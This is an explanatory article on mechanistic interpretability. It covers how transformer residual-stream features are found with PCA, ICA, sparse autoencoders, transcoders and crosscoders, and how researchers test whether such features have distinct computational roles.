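# Do the features found in a transformer's residual stream have distinct computational roles?

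## The residual stream, its parts, and what it means for a part to have a job

A transformer is the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other current language models. It receives a text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. To get from the text to these probabilities, it computes activations, which are long lists of numbers that depend on the text. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a model's behaviour from these internal computations.

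Much work in this field splits activations into recurring parts. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild an activation from a few entries of a large dictionary. Each entry is a feature, with a direction in activation space and a strength on each token. Other methods produce principal components (the directions along which activations vary most), clusters, or dynamical modes (patterns in how activations change from step to step). The word "mode" covers all of these.

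A method can return a tidy-looking mode that the model doesn't use, yet researchers often describe a mode as though it had a job in the model, such as detecting French or triggering a refusal. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that many features that SAEs extract may be non-causal or illusory.

### How the residual stream builds up

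The model first looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, which is the starting state of the residual stream at that token's position. The stream then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel, and one MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block. Every head and MLP block takes the current stream as input, computes a vector, and adds that vector to the stream. Researchers call taking the input "reading" and adding the vector "writing". This description comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

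If $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$, the update has two steps, which Barez and colleagues write as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

$$h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $\mathrm{Attn}_\ell$ is the summed output of all the heads in the layer. Substituting each layer into the next gives

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\right)$$

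The stream at any depth is therefore the embedding plus everything the components have written so far. Components cannot overwrite the stream, so they can cancel an earlier contribution only by adding the opposite vector. The equations omit layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before each component. For a fixed input, this mostly amounts to scaling the contributions by a single factor.

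Each term in the sum depends on the stream as it stood earlier, so removing one early contribution changes the input to every later component and may change what those components write.

Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a "query" vector at the current position and a "key" vector at every position it may attend to. Positions whose keys match the query better receive more weight, and the weights sum to one. The head then takes a weighted sum of "value" vectors from those positions, maps the result back to the size of the stream and adds it at the current position. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides a head into one unit that determines where to attend and another that determines what to transmit. Induction heads, a well-known type, copy earlier tokens.

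An MLP block works on one position at a time:

$$\Delta h = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

The matrix $W_1$ maps the stream into a larger space. The function $\sigma$ then acts on each coordinate separately; the original transformer used ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. $W_2$ maps the result back. Each coordinate of the larger space is a neuron. Its incoming weights determine which pattern in the stream activates it, and its outgoing weights determine the vector it adds to the stream when active. After the last layer, a final map turns the stream into a score for each possible next token.

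### Why single neurons are hard to read

Individual neurons are often poor units to study because many are "polysemantic", meaning that they respond strongly to several concepts that appear unrelated, though some do respond to one recognisable thing. The coordinates of the residual stream are no better. In an MLP block, the function $\sigma$ acts on each axis separately, which gives those axes a meaning, but nothing in the stream singles out one axis over another, and a concept can lie along any direction. Whole components are too coarse, since a single head or MLP block may carry several subfunctions at once, as *Beyond Components* (2025) points out.

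The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through a small example. Two features, each either 0 or 1, share one dimension, and the network stores their difference, $h = f_1 - f_2$. A reader can take the positive part of $h$ as the first feature and the negative part as the second. It is wrong only when both features are active, because they cancel to zero. If each feature is active independently with probability $p$, this reader recovers a share $1 - p/(1-p)$ of each feature's variance, or about 95% when $p = 0.05$. The best linear reader recovers at most half, however rare the features are.

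Three features can share a plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When one is active with strength $t$, a readout along its own direction gives $t$, and a readout along each of the other two gives $-t/2$, which a ReLU removes, so recovery is exact. When all three are equally active, their vectors sum to zero, and no readout, linear or nonlinear, can distinguish this state from one where no feature is active. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, because interference makes it fail when many features are active together.

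A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. If two features lie on perpendicular directions, each rotated 45 degrees from the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both features, yet the directions do not overlap and no information is lost. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and note that dictionary methods can return interpretable features even without superposition.

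A companion hypothesis holds that an activation is roughly a sum of a few meaningful directions:

$$h(x) \approx \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,\phi_i$$

where $\phi_i$ is a fixed direction and $\alpha_i(x)$ is its strength on input $x$. SAEs and most of their relatives assume something of this form. In its favour, simple linear classifiers can detect many concepts in activations, and adding a single direction can change behaviour in a targeted way. Against it, researchers have found features that spread over several interacting subspaces, and algorithmic representations that rely on nonlinear steps. It seems safest to treat the sum as an approximation that holds for some concepts.

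### Separate machinery or shared machinery

A further claim is that different tasks use different parts. In its strong form, each task has its own parts, so the parts that add two numbers are different from the parts that work out who received a parcel. Removing the parts for addition should then leave other tasks largely intact. In its weak form, tasks share general parts and each has only a few of its own, so removing the shared parts should harm every task.

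There is evidence that different tasks share parts. *Talking Heads* (2024) examined a mechanism that two language models use to inhibit selected items in a context, and found that they use the same mechanism in many tasks that involve retrieval from context. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared the circuits for six tasks in five models. A circuit is a small set of parts and connections that researchers hold causally responsible for a behaviour. When the parts were whole attention heads and MLP blocks, removing another task's circuit lowered accuracy on a task about as much as removing the task's own circuit. When the parts were single neurons, removing the task's own circuit lowered accuracy far more, but few of those neurons recurred from one example to the next.

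The choice of parts can therefore determine which form of the claim appears true. For example, two tasks may use different directions inside the same MLP block, and an experiment that removes the whole block cannot detect the difference.

An answer about tasks also doesn't settle whether modes have jobs. A mode that only copied words would have a distinct job, even if it served quotation, form-filling and computer code. Li and Subramani suggest that training may favour reusable operations like this, and that reuse could help a model generalise.

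### Responding, mattering and doing a job

Suppose an SAE finds a feature that is active whenever the model copies a word from earlier in the prompt. One prompt mentions a Mrs Okafor and, some sentences later, ends with "Mrs". The model supplies "Okafor", and the feature is strongly active at the second "Mrs". Three statements about this feature are easy to confuse.

The weakest claim is that the feature responds to copying. Activation records can support this if they include prompts where the model could have copied but did not. Even then, the feature may be responding to something that often accompanies copying, such as a repeated phrase or a personal name. It may also be a by-product that no later component reads.

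A stronger claim is that the feature affects the output. Testing this requires changing the feature and observing the result. If removing the feature lowers the probability of "Okafor", the feature is not just a by-product. But this result doesn't show what the feature contributed, because a model can fail to copy for many reasons, including general damage to the stream.

The strongest claim is that the feature has a particular job, or functional role. That role consists of which inputs set the feature, what reads it, and what changes when it changes. Several roles fit the observations so far. The feature could cause later heads to retrieve the earlier word, lower the probability of words that aren't in the prompt, or raise the probability of the word already ranked highest. It is very unlikely to specify the word itself, because one direction with one strength is the same for "Okafor" as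 for any other word.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They use Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which separates associations, effects of interventions, and counterfactuals about a particular case. In one of their examples, an activation predicts refusals, so a researcher can conclude that refusal is decodable at that layer. If editing the activation changes the refusal rate, the researcher can conclude that the edit has that effect on the prompts tested. Neither result shows that the researcher has found the refusal mechanism.

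In a pilot review of 186 claims from 50 papers, the reviewers judged that readers could take roughly half of the claims as stronger than the evidence allowed. That figure depends on how the reviewers assigned verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" to rungs of the ladder. They attribute the gap between claims and evidence to unsettled terminology rather than unreliable findings.

The definition of "feature" is also unsettled. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines it as a direction that corresponds to an interpretable concept. Barez and colleagues also require the feature to be causally relevant to that concept. A dictionary entry with a convincing label could meet only the first definition.

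### The tests, and where each falls short

Researchers intervene on a mode in two basic ways. Ablation removes the mode or replaces its value to see what the model then gets wrong. For a dictionary feature, this can mean subtracting $\alpha_i\phi_i$ from the stream. Steering adds or amplifies a direction to change the output. Researchers use these and related interventions to test for necessity, sufficiency and specificity. Consistency concerns which parts recur across examples.

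A part is necessary for a task if removing it harms the task more than removing a matched control does. The control is needed because removing almost anything reduces what the network can do. Li and Subramani's controls are randomly chosen parts that match the circuit's parts in number and type. But a part can be necessary for copying simply because everything depends on it, just as a radio needs its power supply to receive any station. Finding no harm is also ambiguous, because another part may have compensated. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) limits the conclusion from an ablation to the conditions tested for the same reason. Joshi and colleagues set a stricter standard by treating necessity as a counterfactual about a specific input, which an average over prompts cannot establish.

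Sufficiency means that the part alone, or its value transferred from another run, reproduces the behaviour. An experimenter might record the copying feature's value in a prompt where the model copies, insert it in a prompt where the model does not, and see whether the model then copies. Success shows that the feature can produce copying in that context, but not that the model ordinarily copies this way. The intervention bypasses whatever would normally have set the feature, and the model may have other, equally effective ways to copy. Joshi and colleagues call what such experiments find a "control handle".

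Specificity means that removing a part harms its own task much more than it harms other tasks. This deals with the power-supply problem, but it wrongly excludes some parts with general-purpose jobs. A feature that really does copy would fail the test if the comparison tasks also involved copying. Conversely, a feature that only carries digits would look specific to addition merely because no other task in the set used numbers.

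Consistency means that the same parts recur across different examples of one task. Without it, a circuit averaged over many examples may describe none of them. But a part that is active on every input is also perfectly consistent, and we learn nothing about the task from it. In Li and Subramani's experiments, the heads and MLP blocks selected for a Boolean logic task recurred reliably across examples, but removing them did little more harm than removing the control. On most tasks, the neuron circuits recurred little across examples, but removing them did considerable harm.

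A feature could pass all four tests without revealing which job it does, so we also need experiments whose results would differ depending on the job. For the copying feature, one option is to amplify it in a prompt where the model's top guess is a word that isn't in the prompt. If the feature raises confidence, the top guess should become more likely. If it suppresses words from outside the prompt, the top guess should become less likely and words in the prompt should become more likely across the board. If it causes later attention heads to fetch one earlier word, that word's probability should rise the most, and those heads should attend more to its position. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels, the lowest being that the feature is merely present in the activations. They reserve the highest level for explanations that correctly predict results of this kind that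 weren't used to form the explanation.

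## How the methods split an activation into parts

For nearly all the methods below, a researcher runs a model on a large body of text and records the residual stream at a chosen layer, which gives one long vector per token. The method then searches for directions that describe these vectors well. Each method defines "well" with a formula, called its objective, which determines which directions it finds. Most methods treat each token's vector separately, but methods for dynamical modes, such as Koopman modes, also use the order of the vectors.

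### Principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) first subtracts the average activation from every vector. It then finds the direction along which the activations vary most:

$$v_1=\arg\max_{\|v\|=1}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(v\cdot h_j)^2$$

The next component is the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to $v_1$. Each later component is chosen the same way, perpendicular to all the earlier ones, until there are as many components as dimensions. The first ten components summarize the activations with the lowest squared error possible with ten directions.

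PCA is therefore good at compression, but it can miss rare concepts. Suppose one feature has strength 10 on one token in 10,000 and is zero otherwise, while another is $+1$ on half the tokens and $-1$ on the rest. The rare feature adds about 0.01 to the variance and the common one adds 1. PCA ranks the common feature far higher, even if the rare one determines the model's output whenever it is active.

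PCA components must also be perpendicular, so they cannot match the overlapping directions that superposition requires. PCA's objective doesn't favor components that stay near zero on most tokens, so a typical activation has sizeable scores on many components.

### Independent components

Independent component analysis (ICA) begins by whitening the activations, which means rescaling the principal components so that each has a variance of one. Every direction then has the same variance, so ICA instead chooses directions whose scores are as far as possible from a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve.

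This criterion is used because a sum of many unrelated contributions tends towards a Gaussian distribution, so scores along a direction that mixes many concepts should look Gaussian. Scores along a direction that responds to one concept should be near zero on most tokens and large on a few.

In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) applied ICA to GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base, using a million activations per layer. Standard ICA software often failed on this data, partly because a few tokens have enormous activations. Liu and Han divided each activation by its length before whitening, and accepted a result once 95% of the components had converged. These changes raised the number of GPT-2 Small layers with a usable result from 2 to 10 out of 12.

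These methods produce a reading map, which gives each component's score on an activation, and a writing map, which gives the direction to add to the activation to raise that score. Scores can be negative, so a component's positive and negative ends may need different descriptions.

One example follows the word "bank" through a short story given to GPT-2 Small. At the embedding, all four occurrences have the same components, because the embedding depends only on the word. In later layers, a bank where someone is sitting on grass has components that annotators labelled as water, sitting and body movement. Another riverbank comes just after a mention of counters and vaults, and it still has finance components. The model processes text from left to right and has not yet reached the words that identify this bank as a riverbank. A decomposition describes what the stream contains at that position,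 which may differ from what a reader of the whole sentence knows.

When a classifier could use only a few features, ICA did about as well as public SAEs and better than PCA. The directions in public SAEs are also less Gaussian than random directions, although SAEs aren't trained for this. The objectives of ICA and SAEs therefore overlap in practice. However, ICA can't find more components than the residual stream has dimensions, so it will miss some features if superposition is extensive.

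### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE has many more features than the stream has dimensions, and relies on only a few being active at once. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) describes SAEs as ICA with an added noise model, so the features only need to rebuild the activation approximately.

The encoder computes a strength for each feature, and the decoder adds up the feature directions in proportion to those strengths:

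$$\alpha_i=\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot h+b_i)\qquad\qquad \hat h=c+\sum_i \alpha_i\,\phi_i$$

Here $w_i$ contains the encoder's weights for feature $i$, $\phi_i$ is the feature's direction, and $b_i$ and $c$ are constants that the SAE learns. Training adjusts all of these to reduce the average of

$$\mathcal{L}=\|h-\hat h\|^2+\lambda\sum_i \alpha_i\,\|\phi_i\|$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss. The second is an L1 penalty on the total strength of the active features, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) used this version on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. The penalty multiplies each feature's strength by $\|\phi_i\|$, the length of its direction. Without this factor, an SAE could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction.

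A two-dimensional example shows what the penalty does. Take the three features from the earlier superposition example, whose directions are 120 degrees apart:

$$d_1=(1,0)\qquad d_2=(-0.5,\,0.866)\qquad d_3=(-0.5,\,-0.866)$$

The activation $(0.5,\,0.866)$ equals $d_1+d_2$. It also equals $2d_1+2d_2+d_3$, because the three directions sum to zero. Both codes rebuild the activation perfectly, so their reconstruction loss is the same. But the first code has a total strength of 2 and the second has 5, so the first gives the SAE a lower penalty and a lower overall loss.

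But the code with the lowest total strength need not match how the model produced the activation. Suppose three attention heads had written $2d_1$, $2d_2$ and $d_3$. The stream would contain the same two numbers, and the penalty would still be lowest for $d_1+d_2$. If strengths could be negative, $-d_3$ would rebuild the activation with a total strength of 1, and the penalty would be lower for that code instead.

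The penalty also leads the SAE to underestimate feature strengths, an effect called shrinkage. With $\lambda=0.1$, the exact code $d_1+d_2$ has a loss of 0.20, all of it from the penalty. Lowering both strengths from 1 to 0.9 raises the reconstruction loss to 0.01 but reduces the penalty to 0.18, so the total falls to 0.19.

The encoder adds errors of its own, so a feature's recorded strength depends partly on the encoder. Suppose the encoder should give $d_1$ a strength of 1 on three activations: $d_1$ alone, $d_1+d_2$ and $d_1+d_3$. Since adding $d_2$ or $d_3$ must not change the result, the encoder's weights for this feature must be perpendicular to both. In two dimensions, only all-zero weights meet that condition, and the feature would then have strength 1 on every activation. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) explains that finding the best sparse code for a given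 dictionary is, in general, computationally hard. The encoder is a fast approximation. A slower search, which repeatedly picks the direction that best matches what is left of the activation, can rebuild the activation more accurately from the same dictionary.

### Other ways to enforce sparsity

The TopK SAE drops the penalty, so its loss contains only the reconstruction error. Its encoder keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. In the example above, $k=2$ allows the exact code $d_1+d_2$ with no shrinkage and rules out $2d_1+2d_2+d_3$, which has three active features.

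Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, found that TopK SAEs reconstructed activations more accurately than L1 SAEs at the same sparsity, and that the gap grew with dictionary size. They trained a TopK SAE with 16 million features on OpenAI's GPT-4. When they replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstructions, the model predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute. The reconstructions therefore omitted or distorted much of what GPT-4 uses at that layer.

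TopK keeps the same number of features, $k$, active for every token, so a comma gets as many as a word that carries far more information. BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a batch of tokens, so some tokens get more active features than others. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that BatchTopK has lower reconstruction error than TopK on GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 32 active features per token.

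The JumpReLU SAE gives each feature its own threshold:

$$\alpha_i=\begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i>\theta_i\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad\text{where } z_i=w_i\cdot h+b_i$$

Suppose $z_i$ is 2 when a concept is present and 0.3 when it is absent. An ordinary ReLU outputs 0.3 for the absent concept, when it should output 0. Lowering $b_i$ by 0.3 fixes this, but it also reduces the output for the present concept from 2 to 1.7. A threshold of 0.5 gives the correct values, 0 and 2.

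Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, combined the threshold with an L0 penalty, which penalizes the number of active features regardless of their strengths. A tiny change in a threshold usually leaves this number unchanged, so it provides no gradient for training the threshold. They therefore estimated how changing the threshold affects the average loss, using activations close to the threshold. On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU reconstructions were at least as accurate as TopK ones at the same sparsity, and people found randomly chosen features from the two methods about equally interpretable. Both methods also produced a few features that are active on more than a tenth of all tokens.

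These variants estimate feature strength better and reconstruct activations more accurately, but they don't give the SAE any new information about how the model uses those activations.

### How sparsity can distort concepts

Some concepts always occur together. Every comma is a punctuation mark, so a natural code for a comma would have one feature for "punctuation" and another for "comma". An SAE can save an active feature by learning a single direction that combines the two. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, describe three distortions that follow from this incentive:

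- Feature splitting: the general "punctuation" feature disappears, and separate features for commas, full stops and question marks replace it.
- Feature absorption: the general feature survives but has gaps. In a small model trained on children's stories, a feature for female words stopped responding to "Lily" once a larger dictionary had a separate feature for that name.
- Feature composition: two independent concepts, such as "red" and "triangle", merge into one feature for red triangles.

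These distortions matter for any claim about a feature's role. The model may have a single quantity for "punctuation mark" that later layers use, while the dictionary has no entry for it. Removing the feature for female words has no effect on "Lily", because the feature fails to activate on that name, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that the model processes "Lily" differently from other female words.

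Low reconstruction loss is weak evidence that a dictionary's features are the model's own units, and adding features can make this problem worse. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could contain a separate feature for every activation. It would reconstruct each activation perfectly with just one active feature, but its features would provide no information about structure.

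The Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, tries to preserve general features. It chooses several dictionary sizes, $m_1<m_2<\dots<m_n$, and requires the first $m$ features to rebuild the activation by themselves at each size:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{m\in\{m_1,\dots,m_n\}}\Big\|h-c-\sum_{i=1}^{m}\alpha_i\phi_i\Big\|^2$$

If a feature for female words in the smallest dictionary does not activate on "Lily", the smallest reconstruction gets worse, because the "Lily" feature that could compensate appears only in a larger dictionary. Bussmann and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs had less absorption on Gemma 2 2B but reconstructed activations slightly less accurately. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cautions that the Matryoshka design does not fully remove the faults of SAEs.

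### Transcoders

An SAE looks at an activation after the model has produced it. A transcoder looks at both ends of a computation: it receives the input to an MLP block and must predict the block's output. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) describes it as a sparse approximation of the block. If $x$ is the block's input, the transcoder computes

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}x+b_{\mathrm{enc}})$$

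and training reduces

$$\mathcal{L}=\big\|\mathrm{MLP}(x)-(W_{\mathrm{dec}}z+b_{\mathrm{dec}})\big\|^2+\lambda\sum_i z_i$$

Each feature has an encoder vector for the input pattern that activates it and a decoder vector for what it adds to the output. Suppose an MLP block writes a direction for "Paris" when the residual stream contains directions for "France" and "capital city". An SAE trained on the block's input might find features for France and capital cities, and one trained on its output might find a feature for Paris, but neither would connect the input features to the output feature. A transcoder could represent the step with one feature whose encoder vector combines the France and capital city directions and whose decoder vector points in the Paris direction.

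Transcoder features come closer to describing a functional role, because a transcoder is trained to predict an MLP block's output from its input. Researchers also use these features to build circuits. But a transcoder can reproduce the block's outputs through internal steps that differ from the block's own, and the attention heads still have to be explained separately.

There is some doubt about how much the new dictionary adds. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". If this is right, the transcoder's dictionary partly repeats neurons that were already in the MLP block.

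*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses transcoders with 163,840 features each and distinguishes two kinds of transcoder. A per-layer transcoder predicts the output of one MLP block. A cross-layer transcoder takes the input to one block and is trained jointly with the other cross-layer transcoders to predict the outputs of that block and later ones. One cross-layer feature can therefore contribute to the outputs of several layers, whereas per-layer transcoders might need a similar feature in each layer.

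### Crosscoders and dependence between layers

The residual stream carries the output of earlier layers forward. If layer 5 writes a direction for French text, that direction may still be present at layers 6, 7 and 8. Four SAEs, one trained on each layer, would represent it as four separate features, and a researcher would have to work out that all four correspond to the same direction.

A crosscoder uses one dictionary for several layers. Each feature has a single strength on a token but a separate direction at each layer $\ell$:

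$$\alpha_i=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_\ell w_i^{\ell}\cdot h_\ell+b_i\Big)\qquad\qquad \hat h_\ell=c^{\ell}+\sum_i\alpha_i\,\phi_i^{\ell}$$

The loss adds up the reconstruction errors at all the layers, plus a penalty on strengths:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_\ell\|h_\ell-\hat h_\ell\|^2+\lambda\sum_i\alpha_i\sum_\ell\|\phi_i^{\ell}\|$$

The penalty is the same for one feature with directions at four layers as for four single-layer features with the same strengths and lengths. But the shared feature takes up one dictionary entry instead of four, which leaves three free to reduce reconstruction errors elsewhere. The lengths of a feature's directions indicate where it appears in the stream and where it fades, and the angles between them indicate whether the model moves it to a different direction. An SAE trained on one layer cannot provide this information about how a representation develops.

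Still, the crosscoder's objective rewards finding patterns that occur together across layers, even if one doesn't cause another. In the version above, the encoder reads all the layers at once, so a feature's strength at layer 5 can depend on information the model computes only at layer 8. Researchers can prevent this by letting the encoder read only the earlier layers, which makes its task more like a transcoder's prediction task.

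*ReSAE* (2026) handles the same overlap differently. It fits a linear map, plus a constant, that predicts a later layer's activation from an earlier one, then trains the later layer's SAE only on the part the map fails to predict. The features should therefore concentrate on changes between the layers that the map can't account for. However, the method could miss a real computation if its result is linearly predictable from the earlier layer.

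### Features that need several dimensions

All the dictionaries described so far give a feature one direction at each place where they rebuild an activation. Some concepts seem to need more than one. Days of the week, for example, form a cycle, with Sunday next to both Saturday and Monday. A single line cannot represent this cycle because it has two ends. Representing it as a circle takes two directions, which span a plane.

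*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) defines a multi-dimensional feature as irreducible if no rotation and shift of the coordinates can split it into two independent parts or into parts that never occur together. If a place's latitude and longitude vary independently, they split into two one-dimensional features. Dog breeds split into parts that never occur together, because a dog that is one breed is not another. The position of a day of the week on a circle does not split in either way, because its horizontal and vertical coordinates constrain each other.

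An SAE tends to split a circular representation of the days of the week into seven features, one for each day. It can then reconstruct each day with one active feature, whereas two directions spanning the circle's plane would often have to be active together, which increases the sparsity penalty. The seven features look like unrelated concepts, although the model may use them as positions on a single circle.

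Engels and colleagues used this tendency to find the circles. They grouped SAE features whose directions were similar, rebuilt activations using one group at a time, and examined the shape of the result. They found circles for days and months in both GPT-2 Small and Mistral 7B, and for the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 Small.

They then tested whether models use the circles by asking questions such as "Which day is two days after Monday?" They located the circle in the activation at the word "Monday", moved the point to another day's position, and replaced the rest of that activation with its average over all the questions. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a question about the other day. When they placed the point at many positions in the circle's plane, Mistral's answer depended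 mainly on the point's angle. This is good evidence that the circle is sufficient to convey which day the question names. Because the rest of the activation was set to its average, the experiment doesn't show how much the model normally relies on any other copies of the same information.

GPT-2 has the circles, but it answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions and 10 of the 144 month questions correctly, where guessing would get about 7 and 12 right. The circles may have some other use in GPT-2, or none, but their shape alone would have wrongly suggested that the model could do the calculation.

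It is unclear how common multi-dimensional features are. Engels and colleagues examined 1,000 groups of GPT-2 features and found few interpretable examples other than those for calendar concepts. They could not tell whether multi-dimensional features are rare, whether most have more than two dimensions, or whether their search missed them. Where a multi-dimensional feature exists, removing one dictionary entry removes only part of it.

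### From 2023 to 2026

Sparse dictionary learning dates from the 1990s, and in 2021 researchers applied it to the residual stream at several layers of a transformer. They used an iterative search, rather than an autoencoder, to compute how strongly each feature was present in an activation. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) became prominent in 2023, when two groups reported interpretable features in small language models.

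Researchers at Anthropic studied a one-layer transformer. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) worked mainly on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. In the early layers, their features got higher automated interpretability scores than principal components, independent components and random directions. By layer 4 the features were only comparable to independent components, and in the last layer they had almost no advantage. Liu and Han later noted that the software used to find the independent components was not suited to such data, so the original gap may partly reflect a weak baseline.

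In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues tested whether the method would work on a large model by training SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images, although the SAE was trained only on text. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest SAE, about 65% of the features never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens. The team acknowledged that it had no rigorous way to check whether the features captured the model's computations. Gao and colleagues published their GPT-4 SAE in June 2024.

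Public collections of SAEs followed, so many researchers no longer had to train their own. According to Liu and Han, training Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection took more than 20% of the computing power used to train GPT-3 and required storing about 20 pebibytes of activations.

Liu and Han (2026) still describe SAEs as the standard tool for finding interpretable directions. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trains SAEs with the older L1 penalty, while *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) uses the newer TopK method to avoid shrinkage. To make dictionaries smaller, Mendoza-Smith restricts each feature direction to a few non-zero coordinates. On Qwen2.5-3B, this cut the number of learned decoder values by a factor of 293 and kept 84% of the ordinary SAE's score for preserving the model's predictions.

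Researchers are also trying methods that do not return a list of directions. For example, natural language autoencoders, cited in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026), produce written explanations of activations.

### What the standard loss leaves out

The standard SAE loss depends only on the activation at one layer, its reconstruction and the strengths of the features, so it doesn't measure how later components use the activation. Suppose the residual stream contains a contribution of length 3 that no later component uses, and a perpendicular contribution of length 0.3 that determines the next word. Omitting the unused contribution adds 9 to the reconstruction loss, while omitting the other adds 0.09. If $\lambda=1$ and each contribution has its own feature, the loss is lowest when the SAE represents the unused contribution and omits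 the one that determines the next word.

SAEs can instead be trained on the model's output. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) inserts the SAE's reconstruction into the model, runs the remaining layers, and penalises any change in the predicted probabilities for the next token. These SAEs needed fewer active features per token to preserve the same performance. Their training objective favours features that matter to the output, but it doesn't specify each feature's role.

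The standard loss also has no term for tasks. Cunningham and colleagues point out that their training did not emphasize any particular task, and neither does training an SAE on general text with any of the sparsity rules above. Such an SAE may well find features with distinct roles, since a model's computations shape its activations. But these roles are a by-product of efficient reconstruction, so researchers have to test for them separately.

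## What theory says can be recovered from activations alone

Suppose two researchers train the same kind of SAE on the same activations, starting from different random weights, and only one finds a feature for legal language. The feature may describe the activations well, but it is a poor candidate for a part of the model, because the model is the same in both cases and only the SAE's starting weights differ.

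A method is identifiable if the data determine a single answer, apart from trivial differences such as the order of the features. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) defines this for SAEs by comparing two trained independently on unlimited data from the same source. After reordering the features and flipping signs where necessary, the two dictionaries must be nearly equal, and their features must have nearly the same strengths on almost every activation. Real SAEs often don't meet this standard.

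If two runs disagree, they can't both have found the model's true features, so agreement between runs is a minimum requirement. It is not sufficient, because a mode that recurs in every run may reflect the method's objective more than the model. PCA, for example, returns the same components every time (unless two have equal variance) but can miss rare features.

### When a sparse code is unique

Even with a fixed dictionary, an activation can be consistent with more than one set of strengths. In the earlier example of three directions 120 degrees apart, $d_1+d_2$ and $-d_3$ are the same activation if strengths can be negative.

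*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) describes a classical condition that excludes such cases. The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. If the spark is greater than $2m$, every code with at most $m$ active features is unique. If two different codes of this kind gave the same activation, subtracting one from the other would show that some set of at most $2m$ directions is linearly dependent, which contradicts the spark. The spark here is 3, so the condition guarantees uniqueness for codes with one active feature but not for codes with two.

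Computing the spark of a large dictionary is intractable. Nelson and colleagues therefore check only combinations of features that occur in the data. If $D$ is the matrix of feature directions, they require

$$(1-\varepsilon)\|\alpha\|^2\le\|D\alpha\|^2\le(1+\varepsilon)\|\alpha\|^2$$

for every $\alpha$ whose non-zero entries all belong to features active in one or other of two observed codes. The difference between two observed codes is such an $\alpha$. If $\varepsilon$ is below 1, two different codes can't produce the same activation. With this condition and enough variety in which features occur together, Nelson and colleagues prove that the codes are nearly identifiable. They also prove that some dictionaries allow two encoders to reconstruct activations equally well while activating different features. A researcher who compares only the dictionaries from two runs could miss this.

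Other theorems cover cases where there are more features than dimensions. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that features are identifiable under several conditions, including a limit on how many features each activation contains. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that SAEs can fully recover features that are extremely sparse and don't overlap. Both results assume that activations are built from sparse features, so they don't establish whether a transformer's activations have this form.

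### Two features that always appear together

Suppose one feature has direction $(1,0)$, another has direction $(0,1)$, and they are always active together, each with strength $a$, so the activation is always $(a,a)$. An SAE with the two original features rebuilds this activation with a total strength of $2a$. A single merged feature with direction $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ rebuilds it just as accurately with a strength of $\sqrt2\,a$, or about $1.41a$. The sparsity penalty is therefore lower for the merged feature, which also takes up only one dictionary entry.

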